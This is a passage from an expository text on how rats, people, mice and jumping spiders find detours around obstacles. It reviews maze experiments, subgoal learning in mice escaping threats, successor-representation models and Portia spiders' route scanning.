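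Hull's theory explains how an animal stops repeating an act that keeps failing, which the test-operate-test-exit unit does not. The rat needs no separate test for failure, because it changes course when the weakening habit drops below the strongest alternative. How long it persists depends on the difference in strength between the two. If each failure still reduced the forward tendency by a quarter, an alternative with a strength of 25 units would take over after a single attempt.

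### A block on a shared stretch

In 1930 Edward Tolman, who thought rats had something like a map, and C. H. Honzik reported an experiment in which rats had three routes to food. Reid and Staddon (1998) describe the maze in *A Dynamic Route Finder for the Cognitive Map*. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest. Path 2 joined path 1 partway along, so the two shared their last stretch, while path 3 joined beyond that stretch.

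The rats first got to know all three paths. They also encountered a block at point A, on path 1 before path 2 joined it. In the test, the experimenters moved the block to point B, on the stretch that paths 1 and 2 shared.

| Block | Paths still open | Next choice in a fixed order | What the rats usually chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A | 2 and 3 | Path 2 | Path 2 |
| At B | 3 only | Path 2 | Path 3 |

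After meeting the block at B, the rats usually went straight to path 3. A rat with the fixed order "path 1, then path 2, then path 3" would have tried path 2 first, just as it would after a block at A, because path 1 fails in both cases. It would then have met the same block from the same side before trying path 3. The rats' choice is more striking given their training, in which path 2 had worked whenever they met the block at A.

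When two paths share a stretch, the failure of one makes the other less likely to be open. Suppose that A and B are each blocked one day in ten, independently of each other, and path 3 is always open. Path 2 is then open on 90 per cent of days. Path 1 fails on 19 per cent of days, and in 10 of every 19 such failures, B is blocked, which also closes path 2. A rat that knows only that path 1 has failed should therefore put the chance that path 2 is open at 9 in 19, or 47 per cent. If path 2 takes 3 units of effort and path 3 takes 5, a rat that first tries the path with the highest chance of success per unit of effort should now choose path 3. A rat that also knows where it met the obstacle can do better, because path 2 is open exactly when B is clear.

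Other psychologists soon disputed the result. F. S. Keller and L. M. Hill published another "insight" experiment in 1936, and Z. Y. Kuo asked in the title of a 1937 paper whether the behaviour was "forced movement or insight". A maze can force a movement if, for example, a running rat tends to swing to one side as it comes out of a path. This alone would not explain why rats respond differently to the two blocks, because they come back down path 1 to the same choice point each time. But the rats had met the block at A before and not the one at B, and an unfamiliar obstacle might upset a habit even if the rat inferred nothing from it about path 2. A good control would be a block in an unfamiliar place *before* the junction. If novelty explains the result, the rats should still choose path 3, but if they know about the shared stretch, they should choose path 2.

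Hull accepted the result and explained it by transfer. In his account, an animal can treat a point along the way as a subgoal with its own family of routes. Paths 1 and 2 both lead to the shared stretch, so frustration there inhibits the tendency to enter either path. Hull did not explain why a block at A leaves path 2 attractive. Presumably the inhibition is strongest for the act that the obstacle prevents, which is part of only path 1 at A but part of both paths at B.

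In 1960 the psychologist J. A. Deutsch gave a related explanation as part of a fourteen-proposition theory of learning. According to Reid and Staddon, he assumed three internal links, one for each path. When path 1 is blocked, the link for path 3 becomes active instead of the link for path 2, because path 2 shares elements with path 1. But paths 1 and 2 share the same elements when the block is at A, so the explanation works only if the rat can mark just the closed stretch as closed, rather than the whole of path 1.

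A simple tree of subgoals has the same problem. If "take path 1" and "take path 2" are separate branches, nothing connects the failure of one to the other. To link them, the tree must divide each path into steps and treat the shared stretch as one step that belongs to both. A block on that stretch can then rule out both paths, leaving only the third.

### Expectation that spreads across a map

To answer Guthrie's objection that a map alone does not make a rat move, Reid and Staddon supplied a rule for reading the map that needs no view of the maze as a whole. Their model represents each place by a unit, with links to the units for neighbouring places. Each unit has a value *V*, the expectation of reward there, and at every time step its value moves towards those of its neighbours:

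Δ*V*ᵢ = (*a* / *N*ᵢ) × Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ (*V*ⱼ − *V*ᵢ)

Here Δ*V*ᵢ is the change in the value of unit *i*, *N*ᵢ is the number of units linked to it, and *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how fast expectation spreads. *K*ᵢⱼ is 1 if units *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise. Expectation therefore spreads from the food through the map much as heat spreads through metal.

Two more rules connect the map to behaviour. The unit for the animal's current position takes a fixed positive value if the animal finds food there and drops to zero if it does not. The animal then moves to whichever linked neighbour has the highest value. If a barrier stops it, the model removes the link between the units on either side.

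Suppose a unit has a value of 0.2, its two neighbours have values of 0.6 and 0, and *a* is 0.5. The differences are +0.4 and −0.2, so the unit gains 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and rises to 0.25. If a barrier cuts its link to the higher neighbour, only the difference of −0.2 remains. The unit now loses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and falls to 0.1. The calculation uses only the values of the unit and its linked neighbours, but as the same thing happens at one unit after another, expectation falls throughout the stretch behind the barrier.

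In Tolman and Honzik's maze, a block at A leaves path 2 as the shortest way for expectation to spread from the food back to the start. After a block at B, expectation can reach the start only along path 3, so the simulated rat should take that path. Reid and Staddon argued this from the structure of the model and did not simulate this maze. Their argument applies once the old expectation has drained from the closed stretch. Whether the simulated rat would switch on its first return from the block, as the real rats usually did, depends on how fast expectation spreads.

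Reid and Staddon did simulate other detours. In a 1929 experiment by Wayne Dennis, blind rats ran around a partition for 87 to 100 trials. When he removed it, they immediately took shorter paths, although 64 per cent of the runs still bent somewhat towards the old route. The simulated rat also kept to the same side at first and straightened its path over several runs. Once it had explored a U-shaped barrier between it and the food, it took nearly the shortest way round. Reid and Staddon suggested that animals good at detours may differ from poor ones in how readily they change their maps, not in how they read them.

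The model cuts links at barriers but does not otherwise explain how an animal forms a map. It also has almost no long-term memory, so a place where the animal has often found food looks much like one where it found food once. Because the speed of spreading is a free parameter, the model predicts the general shape of a search better than any exact path.

If something like this model is right, a rat can behave as if it were choosing among alternatives without storing any. The model contains only places, links between them and a value for each place, with no list of routes, no subgoals and no fallback order. The three paths are part of our description of the maze. Hull's theory also doesn't require the rat to have an overview of the maze, but it does require a separate habit for each route and some way for inhibition to pass between habits.

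### Routes the rat has never travelled

Tolman and Honzik's rats chose between paths they already knew. Later, in 1946, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used another maze to test whether rats would choose a direct route they had never taken.

Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, review the experiment and the attempts to repeat it. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a round table and follow a winding path to food. The only light in the room was a lamp behind the food. After five complete runs, the rats found that path blocked and 18 new paths fanning out from the table. One of them, path 6, led almost to where the food had been. Three rats made no choice, and 19 of the other 53 (36 per cent) chose path 6. The experimenters counted only twelve of the paths, so about four rats would have chosen path 6 by chance.

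Even the original result is open to doubt. All the rats tried the blocked path first, and they took about three and a half minutes on average to choose. The experimenters excluded the six leftmost paths, which were shorter than the rest because of the size of the room, and gave any rat that chose one a second choice. Nine rats chose path 1 at the edge of the fan, about twice as many as expected by chance, but four of them were making their second choice.

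Duvelle and Grieves gathered 13 studies, including the original, which reported 47 experiments with rats, monkeys and humans. They sorted the experiments by the kind of path that subjects chose most often, if they chose it more often than chance would predict:

| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the blocked training path | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
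| A path with no special feature | 13% |
| An outermost path | 6% |
| A path that depended on a visual cue such as the light | 6% |

No study reproduced the original result within the first twenty years. The 17 per cent success rate covers all 47 experiments, some of which deliberately changed the starting position or moved the lamp. But Gentry and colleagues copied the apparatus and training closely, as did Birch and Korn, and neither group found the shortcut preference.

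In later experiments, rats often ignored the lamp or went away from it, which gives little support to critics' frequent suspicion that Tolman's rats had simply run towards it. People, however, seem to rely on such cues. In Wilson and Wilson's *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (2018), volunteers explored a virtual copy of the maze, and those who had no distinctive cue near the goal did not choose the most direct corridor.

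Duvelle and Grieves thought many animals chose neighbouring paths because they had learned to leave the table in a certain direction and took the nearest path that let them do so. They considered this more likely than local repair, in which an animal leaves the old route at the block, goes round it and rejoins the route further on. Animals doing local repair should favour whichever neighbouring path is more likely to meet the old route again, but Duvelle and Grieves found no such preference when they compared the two neighbouring paths across the experiments.

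These failures do not show that rats have no map. The fan of paths was new to nearly all the animals, and a new place can make a rat explore or freeze when it would otherwise look for food. The results also do little to weaken Tolman and Honzik's detour finding, because those rats had used every path before the test. But Duvelle and Grieves, citing a critique by Ciancia, note that the earlier experiment has methodological problems of its own.

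### Barriers that keep changing

A single maze with two blocks can distinguish a rat that tries paths in a fixed order from one that knows the layout, but many different mechanisms would lead a rat to choose path 3. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) compared several mechanisms by repeatedly changing the layout. Their Tartarus maze was a square floor of 100 removable sections, with a hidden goal that stayed in the same place. The experimenters removed sections to create gaps that an animal had to go round.

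Nine rats ran through the real maze for chocolate milk, and 18 people explored a virtual version for money. Both went through the same 25 layouts, with ten trials on each from different starting points and 45 seconds to reach the goal. The experimenters then ran three kinds of learning program, or agent, through the same layouts:

- A model-free agent learns from experience how good each move is from each place. It keeps no record of how places connect, so after a change it goes on making moves that used to work.
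- A model-based agent learns which places connect and searches through possible routes before it moves. It can find the best detour as soon as its map is right, but the search takes a lot of computation.
- A successor-representation agent learns which places it tends to visit after each place, and stores separately how rewarding each place is.

The successor representation gives each place *s* the value *V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′), where *R*(*s*′) is the reward at place *s*′. *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of future visits to *s*′ that the agent expects from *s*, with later visits counting for less. If each move reduces the weight of a visit by a tenth and the agent will reach food worth 10 units in three moves, its present position has the value 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. If the reward from the food doubles, the agent updates that one reward, and the values of all the places leading there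 change at once. If a barrier appears, the agent's expected visits are out of date, and it has to correct them from experience.

In the simulations, model-free agents kept heading for the closed route and often failed. Successor-representation agents made similar mistakes at first but learned to avoid dead ends within a few trials. Model-based agents reached the goal most often.

Of the three types of agent, those with a successor representation behaved most like the rats and people. They best accounted for the moves on 60 per cent of the rats' trials and 70 per cent of the humans', and their routes were the closest overall to those of both species. The model-based agents matched people's overall success better, but their pattern of choices was different.

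People differed from rats mainly at the start of each layout. In the first five trials, people's routes were closer to those of the model-based agents, as if they were working out a detour in advance. In the last five, their routes were closer to those of the successor-representation agents. de Cothi and colleagues suggested that people switch to a less demanding method once it works well enough. But the later starting points also required longer and more complicated routes, so both difficulty and experience may have contributed to the change.

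The evidence for rats is less clear on some measures. The ranking of layouts by how often rats reached the goal did not fit the successor-representation agents significantly better than the model-based ones. All three agents fitted the rats less well than the people. Rats spent more time along the edges of the maze, and the agents did not account for an animal's preference for safer ground.

Brain recordings also suggest that a rat may store the layout of places separately from the connections between them. In an earlier experiment, Duvelle and Grieves recorded from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular location. When the connections between four rooms changed, the rats adjusted their routes, but the cells' activity did not reflect the changes. Reid and Staddon's model similarly separates the units for places from the links that a barrier cuts.

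Tolman and Honzik's maze is a hard test for the simplest form of the successor representation. After one run into the block at B, an agent that learns only from its own moves would begin to lower its estimate for path 1. Its estimate for the entrance to path 2 would still date from when the shared stretch was open, so it would go there next, as a rat with a fixed fallback order would. If Tolman and Honzik's result is sound, rats need more than this kind of learning. One possibility is replay, in which an agent goes back over stored experiences between moves. De Cothi and colleagues suggested replay as a way to make such programs learn faster. With enough replay of its earlier runs, an agent that had met the block at B could lower its estimate for path 2 before trying it.

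## Mice escaping around an obstacle

A maze's corridors and junctions already divide a route into parts, but on an open floor with a single wall, an animal has to find a useful intermediate point for itself. Philip Shamash, Tiago Branco and their colleagues at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London studied how mice do this when a frightening noise sends them running for shelter. The mice soon learned to run first to the edge of the wall and then to the shelter, and they often kept doing so after the experimenters removed the wall.

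### Running to the edge

In *Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations*, Shamash, Olesen and colleagues (2021) put untrained mice on a round platform 92 cm across, with a shelter on one side and a wall 50 cm long across the middle. When a mouse wandered into a zone on the side of the wall away from the shelter, a loud crash sent it running to the shelter in 93 per cent of trials. At first the mice ran towards the shelter and used their senses to get round the wall when they came to it. Within 20 minutes they were heading for one of its edges from the start. A mouse can go by either the left or the right edge, so reaching one of them is a step on the way to the shelter.

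A mouse that runs straight to the edge may be guided by sight, so the experimenters also tested mice in complete darkness. Mice that had spent 20 minutes on the lit platform, including three escapes, still ran to the edge. Mice that had explored for only ten minutes in the light, or only in the dark, did not do so significantly more often than mice on a dark platform with no wall.

The experienced mice must therefore have remembered something about the wall. They may have stored its edge as a place to run to, or they may have remembered where the wall was and worked out a way round it each time. Both lead to the same route while the wall is there. Once it is removed, a mouse that plans from the present layout should run straight to the shelter, while one that still heads for the old edge is using a remembered subgoal. This test works only if the mouse has had a chance to discover that the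 wall is gone. In the main removal experiments, all the mice had visited the place where the wall used to be before they next heard the sound. Many escapes still went by way of the old edge, with no significant decline over later trials or as the minutes passed.

The mice might also have been repeating a movement, such as a sharp left turn followed by a sprint. *Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations* tests this by predicting the direction of each escape from the earlier run with the most similar turn. On a platform with narrow corridors, which forced the mice to repeat their movements, the predictions were nearly perfect, with a correlation of 0.98. On the open platform after the wall was removed, the correlation was −0.03, and guessing the average direction every time would have worked better. So the mice had stored a location, which they could reach by different turns.

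How the mice came to store it was less clear. In *Instinct and learning*, Shamash (2020) reported that just observing the wall did not improve their routes. They began to use an edge as a subgoal only after spontaneously running to one while exploring. But this was a correlation, and mice that ran to the edges might already have understood the layout better.

### Interrupting the practice runs

In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested whether the runs cause the learning by stopping mice from completing them. They used optogenetics to make neurons in the right premotor cortex, which helps control movement, sensitive to light so that a laser could activate them. Two seconds of laser pulses made a mouse slow down, stop and turn left.

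A camera tracked each mouse, and a computer switched on the laser whenever the mouse crossed an invisible "trip wire" on its way from the threat zone to the left edge. The mouse could still reach that edge by walking along the wall or by coming from the shelter. Mice in this group typically set off the laser three or four times, for a total of 20 seconds, and explored the wall and its edge as much as mice that received no pulses. In a separate test, mice did not avoid a chamber in which they had received the same pulses.

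After the mice had explored for 20 minutes, the experimenters removed the wall and began to play the threatening sounds. They scored each escape by its direction, from 0 for the shelter to 1 for the old edge, and counted any score above 0.65 as a run to the edge. In the 2021 study, only about one escape in twenty passed that threshold when there had never been a wall. The table gives the results for escapes on the left side, with eight mice in each group.

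| Runs that the laser interrupted during exploration | Escapes | Aimed at the old edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 42% |
| From the threat zone to the left edge | 23 | 13% |
| The same runs, but only after two free crossings | 23 | 65% |
| From the left edge to the shelter | 23 | 55% |
| From the threat zone to the left edge, but not from the area beside the zone | 19 | 63% |

Mice that explored without interruption aimed at the edge significantly more often than mice that had never encountered a wall, but mice whose runs to the edge had been interrupted by the laser did not.

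The laser does not seem to have taught these mice to avoid the route while leaving their memory of the edge intact. That should also have discouraged the mice that crossed the line twice before the interruptions began, but those mice aimed for the edge in 65 per cent of their escapes. The pulses did not disrupt spatial learning in general either, because the other stimulated groups learned the subgoal.

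Another explanation was that mice learn from a run to the edge only because they reach the shelter soon afterward. Without the laser, they typically reached it 2.5 seconds after a run to the edge. When the laser interrupted them between the edge and the shelter, they took 29 seconds and a much less direct path, but they still learned to use the edge. Mice can therefore learn the subgoal by running to the edge, even if something delays them in reaching the shelter.

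These conclusions rest on few animals. The 13 per cent comes from 23 escapes by eight mice, and the difference from the uninterrupted group has a one-tailed p-value of 0.03. The other groups make a chance result less likely, but every comparison uses the same eight interrupted mice, so if those mice were unusual, all the comparisons would be distorted. Shamash and colleagues wrote that the interruption "abolished" subgoal learning, but their statistics show only a clear reduction and no significant difference from mice that had never met a wall.

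### More than a habit

A behaviourist could still say that the mice had learned a habit. Reaching the edge might itself be rewarding, which would explain why delaying the shelter made no difference, and the habit might persist after the obstacle was removed because it had not had time to fade. Shamash and colleagues objected that mice needed only one or two practice runs, whereas even simple habits usually take tens of trials to train.

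A mouse's starting position also affected its escape route in a way that habit would not explain. Mice that were close to the shelter, in front of the old wall, when they heard the sound ran straight home. Across 207 escapes from the far side, a mouse was more likely to aim for the edge if it started further from the wall's old position and further from the platform's central axis. Its distance from the starting points of its earlier practice runs did not significantly predict its choice. The mice in the last row of the table fit this finding, because they ran to the edge from a zone where the laser had interrupted every practice run.

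Shamash and colleagues then tried to reproduce the results with learning programs on a simulated platform. It was hard to combine the persistence of the mice with their speed. In the 2021 study, mice that explored a platform with a wall but no shelter later ran straight to a shelter when one was added and the wall was removed. They could evidently find the direct route quickly, yet mice that had explored with both a wall and a shelter kept using the edge. A program that immediately updated its map ran straight to the shelter in both cases. Programs that learned gradually kept going round the missing wall in the first case, and in the second they either did the same or never reached the shelter.

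A program with both kinds of learning behaved like the mice. It used a stored route through a remembered subgoal if it had one with a high value, and worked out a new route only if it did not.

To match the trip-wire results as well, the program had to divide the platform into regions and learn actions such as "go from the threat area to the edge area", similar to the "options" computer scientists use to model learned subgoals. It could then use such an action from a spot where it had never practised it. Because the researchers added these features to fit results they already had, the match shows only that such a mechanism could produce the behaviour. Programs that learned one small square at a time found winding routes around both the wall and the trip wire, which the mice did not do. The Q-learning and successor-representation programs also needed tens of practice runs, while a mouse needed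 one or two.

### Choosing among escape routes

The platform experiments do not show how a mouse chooses among several routes to safety. Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022), in *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, connected a threat platform to a shelter by raised runways. In one arena, the central runway pointed straight at the shelter but was a dead end, while a runway on each side reached the shelter. After about ten minutes of exploration, mice that heard or saw a threat chose a side runway with probability 0.82 and the dead end with probability 0.18, over 61 trials with 12 mice. When the central runway was open, they chose it with probability 0.60.

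The mice usually accelerated towards a side path from the start, so they had ruled out the blocked route before they began to escape. In the remaining 18 per cent of cases, the direction of the shelter still seems to have attracted them.

Claudi and colleagues measured this attraction by varying the side paths. When the two paths were equal, mice chose the right one about half the time. This share rose to 73 per cent when the left path was about one and a half times as long as the right, and to 83 per cent when it was about twice as long. In another arena, the paths were equally long, but the right one started at 90 degrees to the direction of the shelter and the left one at 45. The mice then chose the left path in 69 per cent of trials. Claudi and colleagues inferred that mice prefer the route with the shortest distance and the smallest initial angle to the shelter, and give the two about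 equal weight. Longer paths also took more time, so the mice could equally have been responding to duration rather than distance.

Mice already preferred the shorter route the first time they met a threat, after only about four complete trips between the threat platform and the shelter. Claudi and colleagues concluded that mice learn the layout but have an innate rule for valuing the routes. The first trials show that a mouse doesn't need to learn the rule by escaping, but it could have learned to prefer short routes earlier in life, when nothing was threatening it.

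This rule ranks alternative routes, whereas the mice on the round platform had to find an intermediate step. A mouse in the runway arena can compare complete paths without storing any point along them as a subgoal. It also chooses its route in advance, so its ranking is not a list of routes to try if the first is blocked.

### When the wall has gone

The distance an outdated subgoal adds depends on where the mouse starts. Suppose the shelter entrance is 35 cm beyond the line of the old wall and each edge is 25 cm from the centre. The table compares running straight to the shelter with running by way of an edge, from three starting points. The last column gives a threshold for the probability that the wall is still there. Above that threshold, a mouse that cannot tell in advance whether the wall is there should run to the edge. The calculation assumes that a mouse that runs straight and meets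 the wall then follows it to the nearer edge, or to either edge if it meets the wall in the middle.

| Start | Straight to shelter | By way of the edge | Extra distance | Edge is better if the chance of a wall exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the central axis, 35 cm from the wall | 70.0 cm | 86.0 cm | 23% | 49% |
| 20 cm to one side, 35 cm from the wall | 72.8 cm | 78.4 cm | 8% | 26% |
| On the central axis, 10 cm from the wall | 45.0 cm | 69.9 cm | 55% | 76% |

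The detour adds the least distance when the mouse starts far from the wall and off to one side, and real mice were most likely to take it from there. Shamash and colleagues considered this kind of trade-off as one explanation. They also suggested that distant mice cannot rely on local cues, or that mice treat the back of the platform as a single region with its own stored action. The calculation shows that running to the edge can be sensible for a mouse that is unsure whether the wall is still there. But these mice had already visited the place where the wall used to be, so they should have had little doubt that it was gone.

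Panic alone does not explain the persistence. Researchers at the same centre trained mice on a platform with the same geometry to run to a spout for condensed milk when they heard a tone. Cashin-Garbutt (2021) reported in *Navigating to safety by memorising subgoals* that these mice, which had no threat to escape, also kept running to edges that no longer existed.

One reason may be that removing an obstacle causes no failure. A new wall stops a mouse that runs into it, but after the wall disappears, the mouse can still reach the old edge and then the shelter. A check of whether the mouse had reached each of these subgoals would pass. To discover that running to the edge is now unnecessary, the mouse has to try the direct route or compare the two routes in some other way.

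Mice can make such a change. When Claudi and colleagues swapped the long and short runways, both still led to the shelter, so the old choice did not fail there either. Yet after about 15 more minutes of exploration, the probability that mice took the right-hand path, now the long one, fell from 0.64 to 0.32. The old choice was now about twice as long, a much larger penalty than most detours on the open platform. Mice exploring the runways also had to travel the whole of each path, whereas mice on the platform could cross the old wall's position without ever practising a direct run home. Either difference might explain why the mice on the runways updated their routes and those on the platform did not. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* reports a maze experiment in which the goal changed on every trial. The mice mostly chose turns that shortened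 the remaining path, and they showed knowledge of a new layout in their first session.

Brain recordings suggest where a subgoal might be stored. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre (2022) reported that two connected areas, the retrosplenial cortex and the superior colliculus, encode the direction of the shelter and enable a threatened mouse to turn towards it. *The neural representations of spatial subgoals*, a conference abstract by Reggiani and three co-authors (2025), describes recordings from the retrosplenial cortex of mice on a platform divided in half by a barrier with a gap at one end. The mice learned to use the open edge as a subgoal, and the researchers could work out the edge's position from the neurons' activity. Single neurons responded to the edge differently depending on where the mouse was.

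The researchers then moved the gap to the other end, so that the old subgoal no longer led to the shelter. The neural activity came to represent the new edge as the animals' behaviour changed, but having to unlearn the old edge slowed the change. In the removal test, by contrast, the old edge still leads to the shelter, so the mouse has less reason to unlearn it. The recordings do not show that the mice need these neurons to use a subgoal. Testing this would require disrupting the signal for the edge while leaving the signal for the shelter intact.

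## Jumping spiders that take detours

Jumping spiders can head for an intermediate point on a route they have never taken, whereas the mice on the open platform learned a subgoal by running to it. Most of these spiders hunt by sight and stalk their prey instead of catching it in a web. On a plant, the way to an insect may lead down one stem and up another, so the spider has to walk towards something other than its prey and often loses sight of the prey on the way. Anyone who took the *Sphex* wasp as typical of arthropods would expect jumping spiders to fail at this.

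### A lure that disappears

Hill (1979), in *Orientation by Jumping Spiders of the Genus Phidippus*, showed spiders a dead fly on a hair and removed it as soon as they had turned to face it. A spider would walk to the stem of the plant, stop, turn to face the place where the fly had been, and then continue to that place. Hill called the prey's position the primary objective and the stem a secondary objective, which is a subgoal. The turn towards the missing fly shows that the spider keeps track of the prey's position while pursuing the subgoal.

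Hill separated the two orientations by building a frame of rods and paper strips in which the only connection to the fly was off to one side. He alternated between this frame and its mirror image, so a habit of turning left or right would not have worked. Four spiders made a total of 159 runs. In 145 runs, they faced the fly, then made a distinct turn to face the connection before setting off. They ran towards the connection in 150 runs, and two spiders never made a mistake. When a connection was hard to see, spiders usually made a long series of turns, apparently searching for one.

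A spider might face the fly's old position just by repeating its original turn. Hill tested this by letting spiders run along a horizontal bar. Suppose a spider first sees the fly at a distance *D* and an angle θ from the bar, and then runs a distance *S* along it. The fly's old position is now at an angle θ′ from the bar:

tan θ′ = *D* sin θ / (*D* cos θ − *S*)

If a fly is 20 cm away and 35 degrees to one side of a spider's path, the angle grows to 45 degrees after the spider runs 5 cm and to 61 degrees after 10 cm. A spider that repeated its first turn, or added a fixed amount to it, would turn by the same angle however far it had run. Hill's spiders turned further after longer runs, so they were correcting for their own movement. They also took account of the fly's original distance, but only up to a limit that varied between individuals from 10 to 20 cm. They still turned accurately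 when Hill switched off the light as they started running, so they did not need to see anything on the way.

Hill also tested which cues the spiders use to remember the fly's direction. When he rotated a bar by 90 degrees in a vertical plane during the run, the spider kept to the fly's direction relative to gravity. He then rotated an artificial plant about its stem inside a plain white cylinder. In 177 of 210 trials, the spiders faced the branch where they had seen the fly, which now pointed in a different direction. In sunlight and without the cylinder, they faced the fly's original direction in 88 of 112 trials. Spiders can therefore use the plant, their surroundings or gravity to remember where the prey was, depending on the conditions.

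Hill thought that choosing a route required little insight. On a stem, a spider can move in only two directions, and it takes the one that brings it closer to its immediate objective. Each time it turns to face the prey, it can choose a new secondary objective. On this account, the spider finds its subgoals one at a time, without needing to work out the whole route.

### Routes that begin by leading away

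*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that prefer to eat other spiders, takes longer detours. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, placed *Portia fimbriata* on top of a 25 cm tower, from which it could see two dishes. A bent metal rod led to each dish, and a dead spider hung as a lure just above one of the dishes, chosen at random. Once the spider had left the tower, the rim of the dish hid the lure until the spider was well along the correct route. The spider had to walk across the base to the pole at the start of one of the rods. The experimenters counted the first pole it touched as its choice. They tested each spider only once, and none had faced a detour problem before.

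In some of the 12 set-ups, the correct pole was on the far side of the tower from the lure, or the spider had to pass the wrong pole to reach the correct one. The set-ups formed six pairs, and the two set-ups in each pair had the lure above different dishes. The lure's position significantly affected the spiders' choice in five of the pairs. In the sixth, very few spiders chose either pole when the lure was above one of the dishes.

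Tarsitano and Jackson concluded that *Portia*'s choice of route is more sophisticated than Hill's account implied. A spider that only looked for ways to get closer to its prey would not start by walking away from it. Hill's account can explain such a route only if something makes the spider choose the correct pole as its secondary objective.

Many spiders chose neither pole, and 85 per cent of these wandered around the base before walking off. The proportion that made a choice varied between set-ups, but there was no evidence that accuracy did. Tarsitano and Jackson suggested that *Portia* attempts a detour only if it can identify the correct route with enough confidence. The accuracy results therefore cover only the spiders that chose a route, and the others might have done worse if forced to choose.

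Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 species with two walkways and a tower surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. Spiders of every species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. The experimenters removed the lures after the spider left the tower, so it could not see or smell them on the way. According to Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, 251 spiders (94 per cent) chose the correct walkway and 15 chose the wrong one.

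*Portia* does less well when it has to decide whether it needs a detour. Cross and Jackson, in *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, gave *Portia africana* a single winding walkway and sometimes added a causeway straight across the water. Some spiders saw prey from the tower, and others saw pieces of dead leaf. The front of the platform led to the causeway, or to the water's edge when there was no causeway. Spiders could also leave by an exit wall at the back.

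| Seen from the tower | Causeway | Went to the front | Went to the walkway | Went to the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

No spider that had seen leaves took the walkway, so those that took it were not just exploring. Many more spiders went to the walkway when the causeway was removed. But even without the causeway, 22 of the 60 spiders that went to the front or the walkway went to the water's edge. Cross and Jackson thought spiders that reached the walkway simply followed it, but only 14 of the 49 that chose it after seeing prey reached the far end within 45 minutes without turning back. The experiment is therefore better evidence that spiders choose a direction from the tower than that they carry out a complete plan.

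### Following a rail with the eyes

Before leaving the tower, *Portia* pivots more or less in place, pointing its large front eyes at one part of the scene after another. These eyes see fine detail but have a narrow field of view, so the spider must inspect a long route piece by piece. Tarsitano and Jackson found no simple rule linking the type of route to the spiders' choices, and suggested studying this scanning instead.

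Tarsitano and Andrew (1999), in *Scanning and route selection in the jumping spider Portia labiata*, gave spiders two routes to a lure and in some tests made a gap in one of them. In those tests, the spiders inspected both routes and chose the complete one. Two rules described how they scanned. While looking away from the lure along a horizontal part of a route, a spider kept turning in the same direction. When that part ended, it turned back towards the lure.

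These rules can lead a spider to the complete route. Suppose that one rail runs left from the lure and another runs right, that following either rail to its supporting pole would take six glances, and that the left rail has a gap after the second glance. Each time the spider scans right, it takes six glances and reaches the pole, but when it scans left, it reaches the gap after two glances and turns back. After three scans in each direction, it has looked at the right-hand route 18 times and the left-hand route 6 times. If it then walks to the pole it has looked at most, it will choose the complete route.

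At each moment, the spider only has to detect whether the rail continues and remember which way it is turning. It doesn't need to represent the whole route or know that it couldn't cross the gap. Because it scans back from the prey, it can also find a pole on the far side of the tower. Hill's account didn't explain how the spider could choose a secondary objective that is further from the prey, and these rules do.

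A spider that looks at one route more than another might choose it because of the looking, or it might look more because it has already chosen that route. An experimenter could test this by drawing the spider's eyes to one of two equally good routes, for example by jiggling something beside that route's pole. If looking determines the choice, more spiders should take that route.

### Changing the means of escape

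In Tarsitano and Jackson's experiment, nearly half of the spiders on the wrong route gave up at the top of the first pole, although they could not see the lure from there on either route. On the correct route, only 35 per cent gave up before reaching the dish, and they did so at many different points. Tarsitano and Jackson could not explain how the spiders distinguished the routes. The spiders may have compared the direction of the rail ahead with the prey's remembered position, which would require a memory like the one in Hill's spiders. The experimenters ended each test when a spider gave up, so the results don't show whether it would have tried the other route.

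Other experiments tested what spiders do after a failure. The experimenters put a spider on an island in a tray of water, with an atoll around the island. The spider could reach the atoll by swimming the whole way, or by leaping about halfway and swimming the rest. The experimenters decided at random which method would work. They then made waves with a small scoop, which helped the spider across if it used that method and pushed it back to the island if it used the other.

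*Portia fimbriata* usually changed methods after a failure. After a success, it usually used the same method again to cross from the atoll to the edge of the tray. This rules out constant alternation between methods, which would have meant changing after a success too, and a fixed preference, which would have meant keeping the same method after a failure.

The spider can swim or leap, and it can try either first, so if one method fails it has only the other to fall back on. The spiders switched after a single failure. As with the dog's gate, whether it makes sense to switch so soon depends on whether the attempt failed because of bad luck or because the way was blocked.

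A spider could follow the simple rule "repeat what worked, change what didn't" without understanding why it failed. This rule fits the results better than the idea that the spider attributed its failure to the waves. Both methods end with a swim, and the waves can defeat either, so a spider that blamed the waves would have little reason to expect the other method to work. Because the experimenters recorded only two choices, they could not see whether a spider would return to the first method if the second also failed. Testing for a longer fallback order would require a third means of escape.

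The spiders may have brought this rule from hunting. *Portia* plucks the webs of other spiders to control their movements, repeating signals that get a useful response and trying new ones when a signal fails. Cross and colleagues describe a later comparison of nine species, in which the seven that hunt this way solved the island problem and there was no evidence that the other two did. Jackson, Cross and Carter (2006) compared two Philippine populations of *Portia* in *Geographic Variation in a Spider's Ability to Solve a Confinement Problem*. Spiders from Los Baños, a lowland rainforest with many kinds of prey spider, were more likely than those from the mountain pine forest of Sagada to solve the problem and to find web signals by trial and error. Both comparisons suggest that the spiders applied a trial-and-error method that had evolved for hunting to a problem they had never met.

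### A plan of the route or a set of rules

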